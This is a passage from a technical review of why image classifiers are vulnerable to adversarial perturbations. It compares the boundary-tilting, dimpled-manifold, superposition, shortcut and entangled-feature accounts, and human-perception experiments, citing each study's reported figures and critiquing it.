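For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, Tanay and Griffin give the share of images whose predicted class changes when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂:

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ]

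If the variance along the direction of tilt (v_z) is a millionth of the variance across it (v), tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions.

They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. Their account predicts that perturbations against a strongly tilted classifier will be nearly perpendicular to the visible difference between the classes. This prediction doesn't distinguish their account from the view that perturbations carry real evidence. In the earlier example with a coarse and a fine direction, the weights were also about 89 degrees from the line joining the class averages, but using the fine direction raised accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7%.

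Tanay and Griffin make the same distinction. Some tilt lowers the error rate, and any classifier that accurate must have it. Tilt beyond that is a fault, because another classifier would be at least as accurate and harder to fool. In their experiments with support vector machines, this excess tilt appeared when regularisation, which restrains the weights during training, was too weak. The classifier then used low-variance directions to fit peculiarities of the training images, much as the network trained on black and white squares fitted its wrong labels.

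Tanay and Griffin also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that high dimension and linearity are enough to explain adversarial examples. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier of 3s and 7s kept the same error rate, 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool it were just as visible. The pooling model of Tsipras and colleagues also predicts this, since enlarging a picture adds pixels but hardly any independent evidence. Tanay and Griffin disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about what the perturbation looks like, too. They think the weights of such a classifier resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, which makes it a poor model of a deep network whose answer changes when imperceptible noise is added.

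*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. As evidence, it reports that adversarial examples lie closer to the natural images when the network was trained against a stronger attack. But adversarial training should remove both useful and useless tilt, so this result doesn't show which kind the network had.

### The dimpled manifold

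Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, but a few hundred numbers can describe it almost completely. Natural images therefore lie close to a *manifold*, a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* how many directions lead off this surface. A network can classify every image on the surface correctly and still misclassify images just off it.

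Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training could lead to this. In their illustration, images of cats and guacamole are scattered over a flat sheet floating in a box. In simulations with a two-layer network, the boundary moved close to the whole sheet within a few passes through the data, instead of forming vertical walls between the two kinds of image. It then slowly developed shallow dimples, which took it just below one class and just above the other. The score changes steeply in the vertical direction, so shallow dimples are enough to fit the labels.

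The smallest change that makes the classifier label a cat "guacamole" therefore moves the image straight down through the boundary, not across the sheet towards real pictures of guacamole. This would explain why perturbations are small and look like noise.

To test the prediction on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The list had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used only two classes each. They then divided each PGD perturbation into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it.

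| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation divided by the length of its part along the sheet | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the attack's effect from the part along the sheet | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed by an attack confined to the sheet, relative to an unrestricted one | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

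The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the sheet, as predicted, but random vectors are too, because the sheet has few dimensions. A ratio higher than that of random vectors would show that the network is more sensitive to directions off the sheet, but only CIFAR-10 has such a ratio. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST does not have one because a linear classifier can handle it.

The last two rows add little independent evidence because both can be estimated from the first ratio. If the score is roughly linear over short distances, the share of an attack's effect that comes from the sheet, when the attack follows the score's slope, should be one divided by the square of the first ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%. Confining the attack to the sheet should multiply the distance by the first ratio. Both predictions are close to the measured values.

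The small part of the perturbation along the sheet often made visual sense. In an attack that changed an 8 into a 2, it began to open the loops of the 8. In another that changed a plane into a ship, it coloured the grass blue. Shamir and colleagues therefore associate directions along the sheet with robust features and directions off it with non-robust ones, and regard the two theories as complementary. They still disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about adversarial training, which they think mainly deepens the dimples and does not teach the network different features.

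They also have a geometric explanation for the class-shifted set. If the first network's boundary runs just below the cats and just above the guacamole, the attack moves cats down and labels them "guacamole", and moves guacamole up and labels it "cat". They argue that a second network will bring its boundary close to the displaced images and then bend it back part of the way, almost to where the first network's boundary was. The second network would then classify ordinary images correctly, although those images don't differ in the vertical direction.

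This is a serious alternative to the idea that the perturbations contain real evidence, but the argument for it relies on a drawing. A flat boundary through the middle of the original sheet would separate the displaced images just as well, and would leave the ordinary images exactly on it. The theory also has trouble explaining Nakkiran's perturbations. They crossed the first network's boundary too, yet the second network learned the shifted labels. To explain the difference, the theory would have to specify which vertical directions different networks share. Shamir and colleagues name transfer between networks as their main open problem.

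### Features that overlap inside a network

According to a more recent explanation, the sensitive directions result from how a network stores information. Researchers who study how networks work internally often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers that the layer produces for an image. A layer with 100 activations has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly. This works well as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this overlap, called *superposition*, might cause adversarial examples.

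If feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is active to the degree aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is *interference*, activity in other features that the network mistakes for activity in feature j.

Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features as directions in 100 dimensions, and any two directions overlap by +0.1 or −0.1. A natural image that activates five features to degree 1 typically shifts the reading of another feature, j, by about 0.2. If an adversary changes each of the 999 features other than j by only 0.01, matching the sign of each change to that feature's overlap with j, the shifts add up and raise the reading of j by about 1, as if j were fully present. Changes of the same size with random signs would shift it by about 0.03. Weak correlations add up in the same way, except that the small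 changes in this example needn't have anything to do with the class.

#### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. Because the rule is explicit, they could calculate whether a perturbation had changed the right answer, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

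The network was linear and had to represent k classes with only m numbers. When m equalled k, it could keep the classes perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell as k rose. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues also derive the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k, which is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Here W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient that PGD follows.

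Stevinson and colleagues squeezed seven classes into two numbers and varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. The data can therefore make separate networks share a weakness, even though the perturbation doesn't change the right answer.

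They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". They tested whether overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects by correlating the overlaps with the score changes, leaving out the original and target classes. With two numbers in the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten numbers, the network was most like an ordinary one and its accuracy was 89.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.16, so this network gave the weakest evidence for interference.

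Ordinary training can also create a narrow layer. On CIFAR-10, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced that number to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

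#### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is active less often. Across 30 networks that differed in how often features were active, vulnerability mostly rose with superposition. It dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that the arrangement of features also matters.

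They also found the reverse effect. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and the network with standard training had about twice as much interference as the robust one they compared it with.

Nobody can count the features in a full-sized network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ImageNet classifiers. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for classifiers trained against larger perturbations, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD increased the average number of active features in the last stage of a standard network from 126 to 351, whereas the one-step attack barely changed it.

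However, reconstruction could also improve because a network that ignores fine detail may have simpler activations, which would be easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't measure how much of its vulnerability comes from interference.

#### Which features adversarial training drops

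In an August preprint, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asks why adversarial training has this effect. He used the same kind of small network but labeled 30 of the 100 features robust and the other 70 non-robust in advance. He multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. He trained networks at four levels of sparsity, the probability that a feature is inactive: 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90.

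At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features and kept the other 30. The network with standard training kept all 100 at the two highest levels, so there was room to store them. Elimadi infers that adversarial training first discards non-robust features, and that having fewer features to store then reduces superposition.

The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes it likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the input's average length, or five to seven times the full strength of a non-robust feature. The adversary could easily erase or imitate such a feature, and dropping it added very little to the network's reconstruction error, because errors in a robust feature could be 900 times as large. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features than standard training.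 The networks reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, so "non-robust" here means weak, rather than useful but fragile.

If his explanation is right, it weakens part of Gorton and Lewis's case, because adversarial training would reduce superposition even if fragile features, rather than their overlaps, made the network vulnerable. The stronger evidence for interference comes from experiments that change superposition directly, which researchers have so far done mainly in small artificial networks.

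### Telling interference from useful signal

Whether perturbations transfer between networks can't by itself settle whether they exploit faults of the trained model. Engstrom and colleagues count the perturbations that Nakkiran built as further evidence for their own view, because the ones that don't transfer are also the ones that teach a new network nothing. They report that his result fits the existing trend between how well perturbations transfer and how well networks learn from the perturbed images. But the ring of classes in the artificial task shows that interference can transfer too, if the data lead different networks to the same arrangement.

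Training a new network on relabelled images is a better test, though Gorton and Lewis think that perturbations that work through interference can pass it. They suggest that perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves and affect the target class only through interference. But if an attack raised the score for "cat" by adding faint traces of wheels, a new network that learned from those traces would tend to classify trucks as cats. It could avoid this only if its own features overlapped in much the same way as the first network's, which Gorton and Lewis don't test.

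A more direct test would measure whether the patterns that a perturbation adds predict the class on new, unaltered images. If the patterns come only from interference, they shouldn't. A second test would give the network more room to store its features while keeping the data and the accuracy the same. This should reduce vulnerability due to interference, but a fragile pattern that predicts the class would still be useful to learn. The two causes can also combine, since a network may store a predictive but fragile pattern in a direction that overlaps with those of other features.

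Engstrom and colleagues reply that none of these faults explains what standard attacks do. Standard networks trained on the black and white squares stay robust if the labels are correct or the training doesn't overfit. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, new networks learned something about real images from ordinary PGD perturbations, even in Nakkiran's replication, where accuracy on the true labels was 24% and 33%.

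## The view that the patterns are shortcuts or fragments of visible features

The networks that learned from ordinary PGD perturbations had the same task as the networks under attack, matching images with class labels. A pattern that helps with this task might be useless for any other. Or it might be a small piece of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose, and so less alien than it looks. Researchers who hold either view accept that the patterns predict labels but dispute what the patterns are.

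### Learning from the patterns without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class. Since even a mark like that can determine a network's answer, they argue, success at classification doesn't make a feature truly useful. A truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They chose three methods that train on images without labels:

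- *Contrastive learning* makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to give the two copies similar outputs and different images different outputs.
- *Masked image modelling* hides parts of an image, and the network learns to fill them in.
- *Diffusion models* learn to restore images after random noise has covered them.

Each method produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. To measure how well these numbers predict the image's class, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on each encoder's output.

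They extracted the features much as Ilyas and colleagues built the robustified set and its control. They limited each change to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 when extracting non-robust features from a standard network, so a truck rebuilt to match a frog still looked like a truck. They set no limit when extracting robust features from an adversarially trained network, so the truck could visibly turn into a frog.

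They trained each encoder on one of these sets, trained the probe on the same images with their new labels, and tested both on ordinary images. The methods differ in accuracy even on the original data, so the score is a ratio:

relative usefulness = (accuracy after training on the extracted features) / (accuracy after training on the original images)

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives these scores for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

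| Dataset and features | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

When trained with labels, the CIFAR-10 network learned slightly more from the non-robust features than from the robust ones. Every method that trained without labels learned much less from the non-robust features. Li and colleagues take a feature's lowest score across the four methods as its true usefulness. On CIFAR-10, that score is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels.

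The low scores are still above zero. Li and colleagues report elsewhere that a contrastive encoder with a probe classified 78.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. If that is the right baseline, the score of 0.433 corresponds to about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The contrastive encoder therefore picked up part of the signal without labels.

### Features extracted from the other methods

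Li and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. They attacked the encoders that had learned without labels, collected the patterns that those encoders respond to, and trained all four kinds of network on them. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the altered images began as random noise:

| Patterns taken from | With labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
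| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked encoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion encoder | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learned most from its own patterns, though for the masked encoder the margin over contrastive learning was only half a point. The first row is the best evidence for the shortcut view. A network trained with labels normally learns any pattern that predicts them, but here it learned little from patterns that a contrastive network used to reach 60% accuracy. Part of the gap may come from training only on noise-like images, which could leave a network poor at classifying photographs. When the altered images began as photographs, accuracy with labels rose to 22.2% and contrastive accuracy fell to 41.8%, halving the gap.

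Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. Perturbations made for one network trained with labels fooled networks of other designs trained with labels, but rarely fooled a network of the same design trained another way. Li and colleagues infer that the training method matters more for transfer than the network's design.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how the attack is set up. Li and colleagues perturbed images to raise the contrastive loss and measured the effect on classification. With the usual contrastive set-up, accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they left out the random cropping and recolouring and the extra layers that contrastive training adds, it fell to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues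 acknowledge that the division between training methods is not absolute.

### Does a real feature have to work under every training method?

The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed images could classify unaltered photographs, so the patterns must occur in those photographs and correlate with the class. This distinguishes the patterns from a backdoor's planted mark, which doesn't occur in ordinary photographs and so can't help a network classify them.

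A training method can also ignore a feature that predicts the class very well. In the earlier example with a coarse and a fine direction, suppose an encoder is trained to compress each image to one number and reconstruct the image from it with the smallest squared error. The fine direction accounts for about 0.025% of the total variance, so the encoder keeps almost only the coarse direction. A probe on that number is right 84.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a probe on the fine direction alone.

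The extracted features in Li and colleagues' experiment are at a similar disadvantage. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.25, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 makes up about 0.13% of the image's variance. A network that learns by filling in missing pixels loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Contrastive learning actively trains the network to ignore anything that cropping and recolouring alter, which may well include faint pixel patterns. The robust features were not limited in size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fragility from the effect of faintness.

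A linear probe can also miss information, because it measures only what a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs can recover. An encoder might keep a pattern in a form that only a more flexible classifier could use. Poor transfer between methods shows that the other objectives don't reward these patterns much, but the patterns may still carry evidence about the class.

These objections do not refute Li and colleagues' narrower claim. Many methods learn the shape of a frog because shape accounts for so much of the image, whereas the fragile patterns are useful mainly to a model trained only to predict the label. The fragile patterns therefore fit the definition of a shortcut as a pattern that fails when the training method changes, though they can still be real regularities in the data.

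### Robust features under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues also questioned the other half of the original experiment, in which standard training on the robustified set gave a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues measured 21.85% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In Li and colleagues' version, accuracy was 15.2% under PGD but only 3.4% under AutoAttack. When they made the images from a network robust to ℓ∞ attacks and tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness steps, accuracy was 17.9% under PGD and 0.4% under AutoAttack. They suspect that PGD overestimated robustness in the original experiment too.

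However, their own appendix reports AutoAttack results for labelled training on an ℓ2 robustified set with different random alterations of the training images. Accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 8.2% without alterations, 19.5% with random flips and crops, and 20.8% with colour changes added, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had found with a weaker attack. Much of the apparent failure may therefore come from the details of training.

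The result for encoders trained without labels holds up better. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that none of these encoders exceeded 3% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained on robustified images, and that training on ordinary images gave about the same accuracy. Li and colleagues say that random alterations during the probe's training did not help either. Removing fragile patterns from the images can make a network trained with labels more robust, but it evidently doesn't do so for every kind of learner. Li and colleagues infer that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

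### One-class classifiers and image-text encoders

A *one-class classifier* learns to recognise one kind of object and reject everything else, including things it never saw in training. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024), Lau, Wang and colleagues built three such classifiers to detect drones. Each used a small network already trained on ImageNet, with new final layers fitted to 328 pictures of drones and 328 of birds and airliners. Lau and colleagues then perturbed the images towards random labels and trained new classifiers on the perturbed images.

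The new classifiers labeled test images perturbed in the same way almost perfectly for two of the three networks, but did no better than chance for the third, EfficientNetB0. Lau and colleagues conclude that a network can learn fragile features that are useless for its task.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good score on perturbed test images shows only that the attack changes images in a consistent way. When Lau and colleagues used unaltered test images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, all three classifiers were at chance for the largest perturbations. For smaller ones, the classifier based on ResNet18 could tell drones from birds to some extent, with an average precision of almost 0.5, where chance is 0.256 and a perfect score is 1. Their two main ℓ∞ budgets were also very large, at 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps, which is clearly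 visible.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with their captions. It describes single perturbations that work on many images and transfer to other models, datasets and tasks. Patterns tied to one task shouldn't transfer so widely. But the attack uses many models together to find perturbations that transfer, so it provides little evidence about ordinary perturbations.

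*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares how well encoders predict which of two images people find more similar to a third. Adversarially trained CLIP encoders did considerably better than standard ones, even without an attack. The fragile patterns therefore seem to make encoders worse at matching human judgements of similarity. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that a pattern's usefulness depends on the task, but neither CLIP study measures whether a second encoder can learn about the class from the perturbations alone.

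### Fragments of visible features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon ask what a fragile feature responds to in an ordinary photograph. They distinguish three types of feature:

- A robust feature responds to a large pattern that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- An entangled feature responds to a small, predictive part of such a pattern, such as the texture of the dog's nose. It is non-robust because a tiny change can imitate or erase the part.
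- An artefact feature responds to a regularity of the dataset that has nothing to do with the visible dog. It is non-robust too.

Their hypothesis is that many non-robust features are entangled with visible ones, so that adversarial examples don't depend on dataset artefacts alone.

A perturbation that exploits an entangled feature can still look like noise, because the smallest change that activates a feature may look nothing like what normally activates it. Suppose a dog's nose consists of a dark blob covered in fine grain, and a network's feature responds mainly to the grain. In photographs, the grain and the blob occur together, so the feature does detect noses. An attacker has no reason to draw the blob, because the grain alone activates the feature and uses far less of the perturbation budget. The perturbation therefore contains only the grain, scattered over a picture of something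 else, and a viewer sees noise.

#### Testing fragile features on robustified images

To test the hypothesis, Springer and colleagues combined two methods that Ilyas and colleagues had used separately. They trained classifiers on the randomly relabelled and class-shifted sets, then evaluated them on robustified *test* images.

If the non-robust features these classifiers learned responded only to artefacts, they should not respond to the rebuilt images. The classifier trained on the randomly relabelled set would then perform at chance, and the one trained on the class-shifted set would fall below chance, because it has learned to attach visible features to the wrong labels. If the features respond to parts of visible patterns, they should still help the classifiers label the rebuilt images correctly.

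The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a 64-by-64-pixel version of the nine broad ImageNet classes. Each ε is the ℓ2 budget used to train the network that rebuilt the images:

| Training set | Original test images | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, randomly relabelled | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, class-shifted | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
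| ImageNet, randomly relabelled | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, class-shifted | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

All the classifiers did better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine ImageNet classes if they are equally common. The class-shifted results are again the stronger evidence, because leaked robust features can't explain them.

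On CIFAR-10, though, the class-shifted classifier scored only one to four percentage points above chance. Springer and colleagues treat its accuracy as a lower bound on what entangled features contribute, because the visible features reduce that accuracy. That is reasonable, but such a low bound does not establish how much of the original 21.9% came from artefacts.

The rebuilt images may also contain artefacts, because rebuilding an image may alter the ignored features and a network trained against tiny perturbations probably still uses some fragile patterns. This objection applies less to the columns for ε = 1/2 and ε = 1, where the class-shifted classifiers were no less accurate than at ε = 1/16. The experiment is good evidence that some fragile features overlap with visible ones, but it doesn't estimate what proportion do.

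#### Which features different networks share

A visible pattern may have many fragments that predict the class equally well. One network might identify dogs by the texture of the nose and another by the edge of the ear. If so, separate networks should agree more on whole patterns than on fragments.

Springer and colleagues tested this by giving a standard CIFAR-10 network test images rebuilt from other networks' features. The standard network classified 58.3% correctly when the other network had standard training, and 79.9% when it had adversarial training with ε = 1/16. Accuracy peaked at ε = 1/32 and fell to 56.3% at ε = 1. So a small amount of adversarial training produced features that overlapped much more with the standard network's.

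They found the same pattern in attacks. Perturbations made for a standard network rarely caused networks of other designs to predict the attacker's chosen class. Perturbations made for a network trained with ε of about 1/16 succeeded far more often within the same ℓ2 budget of 2.

These results fit the view that the patterns are fragments of visible features, but they could have other explanations. A training budget of 1/32 is one-sixteenth of the budget Ilyas and colleagues used in their attacks on CIFAR-10, so the widely shared features may still be fragile at ordinary budgets. Slight adversarial training could also help by removing faults specific to one network, of the kind Nakkiran exploited.

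### What people perceive

If some fragile patterns are parts of visible features, people might respond slightly to patterns they would call noise. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested this by showing images too briefly for people to classify them perfectly.

They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They also added a first layer to each network that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough to notice, but people with unlimited time could still tell what the picture showed.

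Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The picture had either a perturbation towards the wrong class or the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation degrades the picture about as much, but it no longer lines up with the picture and has little effect on networks.

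In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a person choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". This tests whether the perturbation can steer the choice rather than just cause errors. Elsayed and colleagues report that perturbations that transfer between networks influence people's answers.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same number of people, the same pairs of classes and the same limit on perturbation size. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points.

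Part of this effect may have occurred because the perturbation happened to cover the parts of the picture that people needed. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. That gap is nearly as large as the one for brief viewing.

#### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then designed three experiments that avoided both brief viewing and large perturbations. Each person viewed two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The maximum change to a pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps.

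| The two versions | People | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of the named class, made more or less like that class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| A picture of another class, with a perturbation towards the named class or its mirror image | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| A picture of another class, perturbed towards either of two further classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

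The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The bias was reliable for every class tested, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

The last experiment is the most convincing. People compared two versions of a picture, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", when the picture showed neither. In some blocks of trials they had to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. If they only preferred the cleaner picture, they would choose the same version in both cases, and the average bias would be zero.

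The effect is real but small. People chose the predicted version roughly 55% of the time, while similar changes reverse a network's answer. The method is also designed to bring out weak influences, since the main content of the two pictures is identical. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude only that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same statistics of natural images. They also found that networks that rely more on shape agree better with human perception, as the fragment view would predict if shape-based networks respond to larger pieces of the object.

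#### Guessing what a machine would answer

Earlier experiments used more conspicuous images, and their results conflict. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people can anticipate how a network will label images designed to fool it, including television-like static, altered digits and photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across people and images.

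Dujmović and colleagues think people were mostly making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Their criticism applies less to the side-by-side experiments, where the two pictures are nearly the same and each answer is the target in turn. But it is a good reason not to conclude from one successful set of images that people can read adversarial perturbations in general.

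### Artefacts that may still carry knowledge

A pattern that people can't see at all might still be worth knowing about. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples may be artefacts, meaning by-products of how a network processes its input, and that this alone doesn't make them worthless. Lens flare is a comparable artefact. The bright circles it leaves in a photograph aren't objects in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to infer where the sun was.

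On this argument, whether to use or discard a pattern depends on what produces it and when it stops being reliable. Calling it an artefact doesn't settle the question. Neither does a high score on test images, because those images usually share the conditions that make the pattern work.

The distinction matters in medicine, where Mouton and colleagues found that fragile features alone could predict diagnoses better than chance. Such a feature might reflect a change in the tissue that doctors haven't learned to see, or it might come from the scanner that a particular hospital uses for its sickest patients. A tissue change should still predict the diagnosis at another hospital, but a scanner artifact would not. Without images from another hospital, researchers can't distinguish the two through perturbation experiments or human inspection.

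## Whether the signal lies in the data or in the trained model

A trace of the scanner and a change in the tissue are both present in the images. A fault of the trained network isn't, so researchers can look for one by comparing networks. They can train a new network on the perturbed images, try the same perturbations on other networks, or retrain the attacked network from different random starting weights. The three views lead to different expectations:

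| Test | Real evidence about the class | Faults of the trained model | Shortcuts or fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on perturbed images with the target labels | It can classify ordinary images | It can't | It can, but if the patterns are shortcuts, only when it trains with labels |
| Try the perturbations on other networks | They often work | They rarely work, unless the data lead networks to the same fault | They work on networks with the same training method (shortcuts) or the same choice of fragments |
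| Show the perturbed images to retrained copies of the attacked network | The copies usually react too | The copies rarely react | The copies react if they use the same shortcut or fragment |

Ilyas and colleagues ran the first test with their relabelled sets, and new networks trained on them learned to classify ordinary images. Several researchers then asked whether something other than fragile, predictive patterns could have produced that result.

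### Visible features that leak into the perturbations

A classifier can learn from even the faint leakage of visible features that is possible in the randomly relabelled set. In Engstrom and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, the leaked feature agrees with the new labels by only 0.1 on average, but the predictions of a linear classifier trained on this feature alone depend only on the sign of that agreement. It would learn that high values mean "cat" and would classify every ordinary image correctly. With 50,000 training images, chance correlations are typically around 0.005, so training would easily pick up an agreement of 0.1.

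In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier can learn this way. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, as features. Because the features are linear, he could calculate the worst perturbation exactly, without relying on an attack to find it. At least 80% of the robust classifier's predictions on test images stay the same under any change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.25. He then trained new linear classifiers on the relabelled sets, using only these ten features, and tested them on ordinary images. The classifier trained with random targets reached 23.5% accuracy and the one trained with class-shifted targets reached 6.81%, compared with 10% for guessing.

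Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 87.9% is the figure Ilyas and colleagues give for Restricted ImageNet. Their network trained on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 set reached 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so leaked features can supply 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more. But the estimate measures what a classifier can learn from leaked features alone. A network that also has stronger, invisible evidence might not use them.

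The class-shifted set resists leakage because its visible features initially point strongly to the wrong label. Goh's argument may have a gap, because he guaranteed that features were robust only to perturbations of length up to 0.25, while the attack could reach 0.5. But if the larger attack had reversed these features, the classifier trained on them in the class-shifted set would have scored above chance, and it scored below. Leakage therefore gives good reason to distrust the exact figure for random targets, but it can't explain the 43.7% reached by a network trained on the class-shifted set.

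### Learning from another network's mistakes

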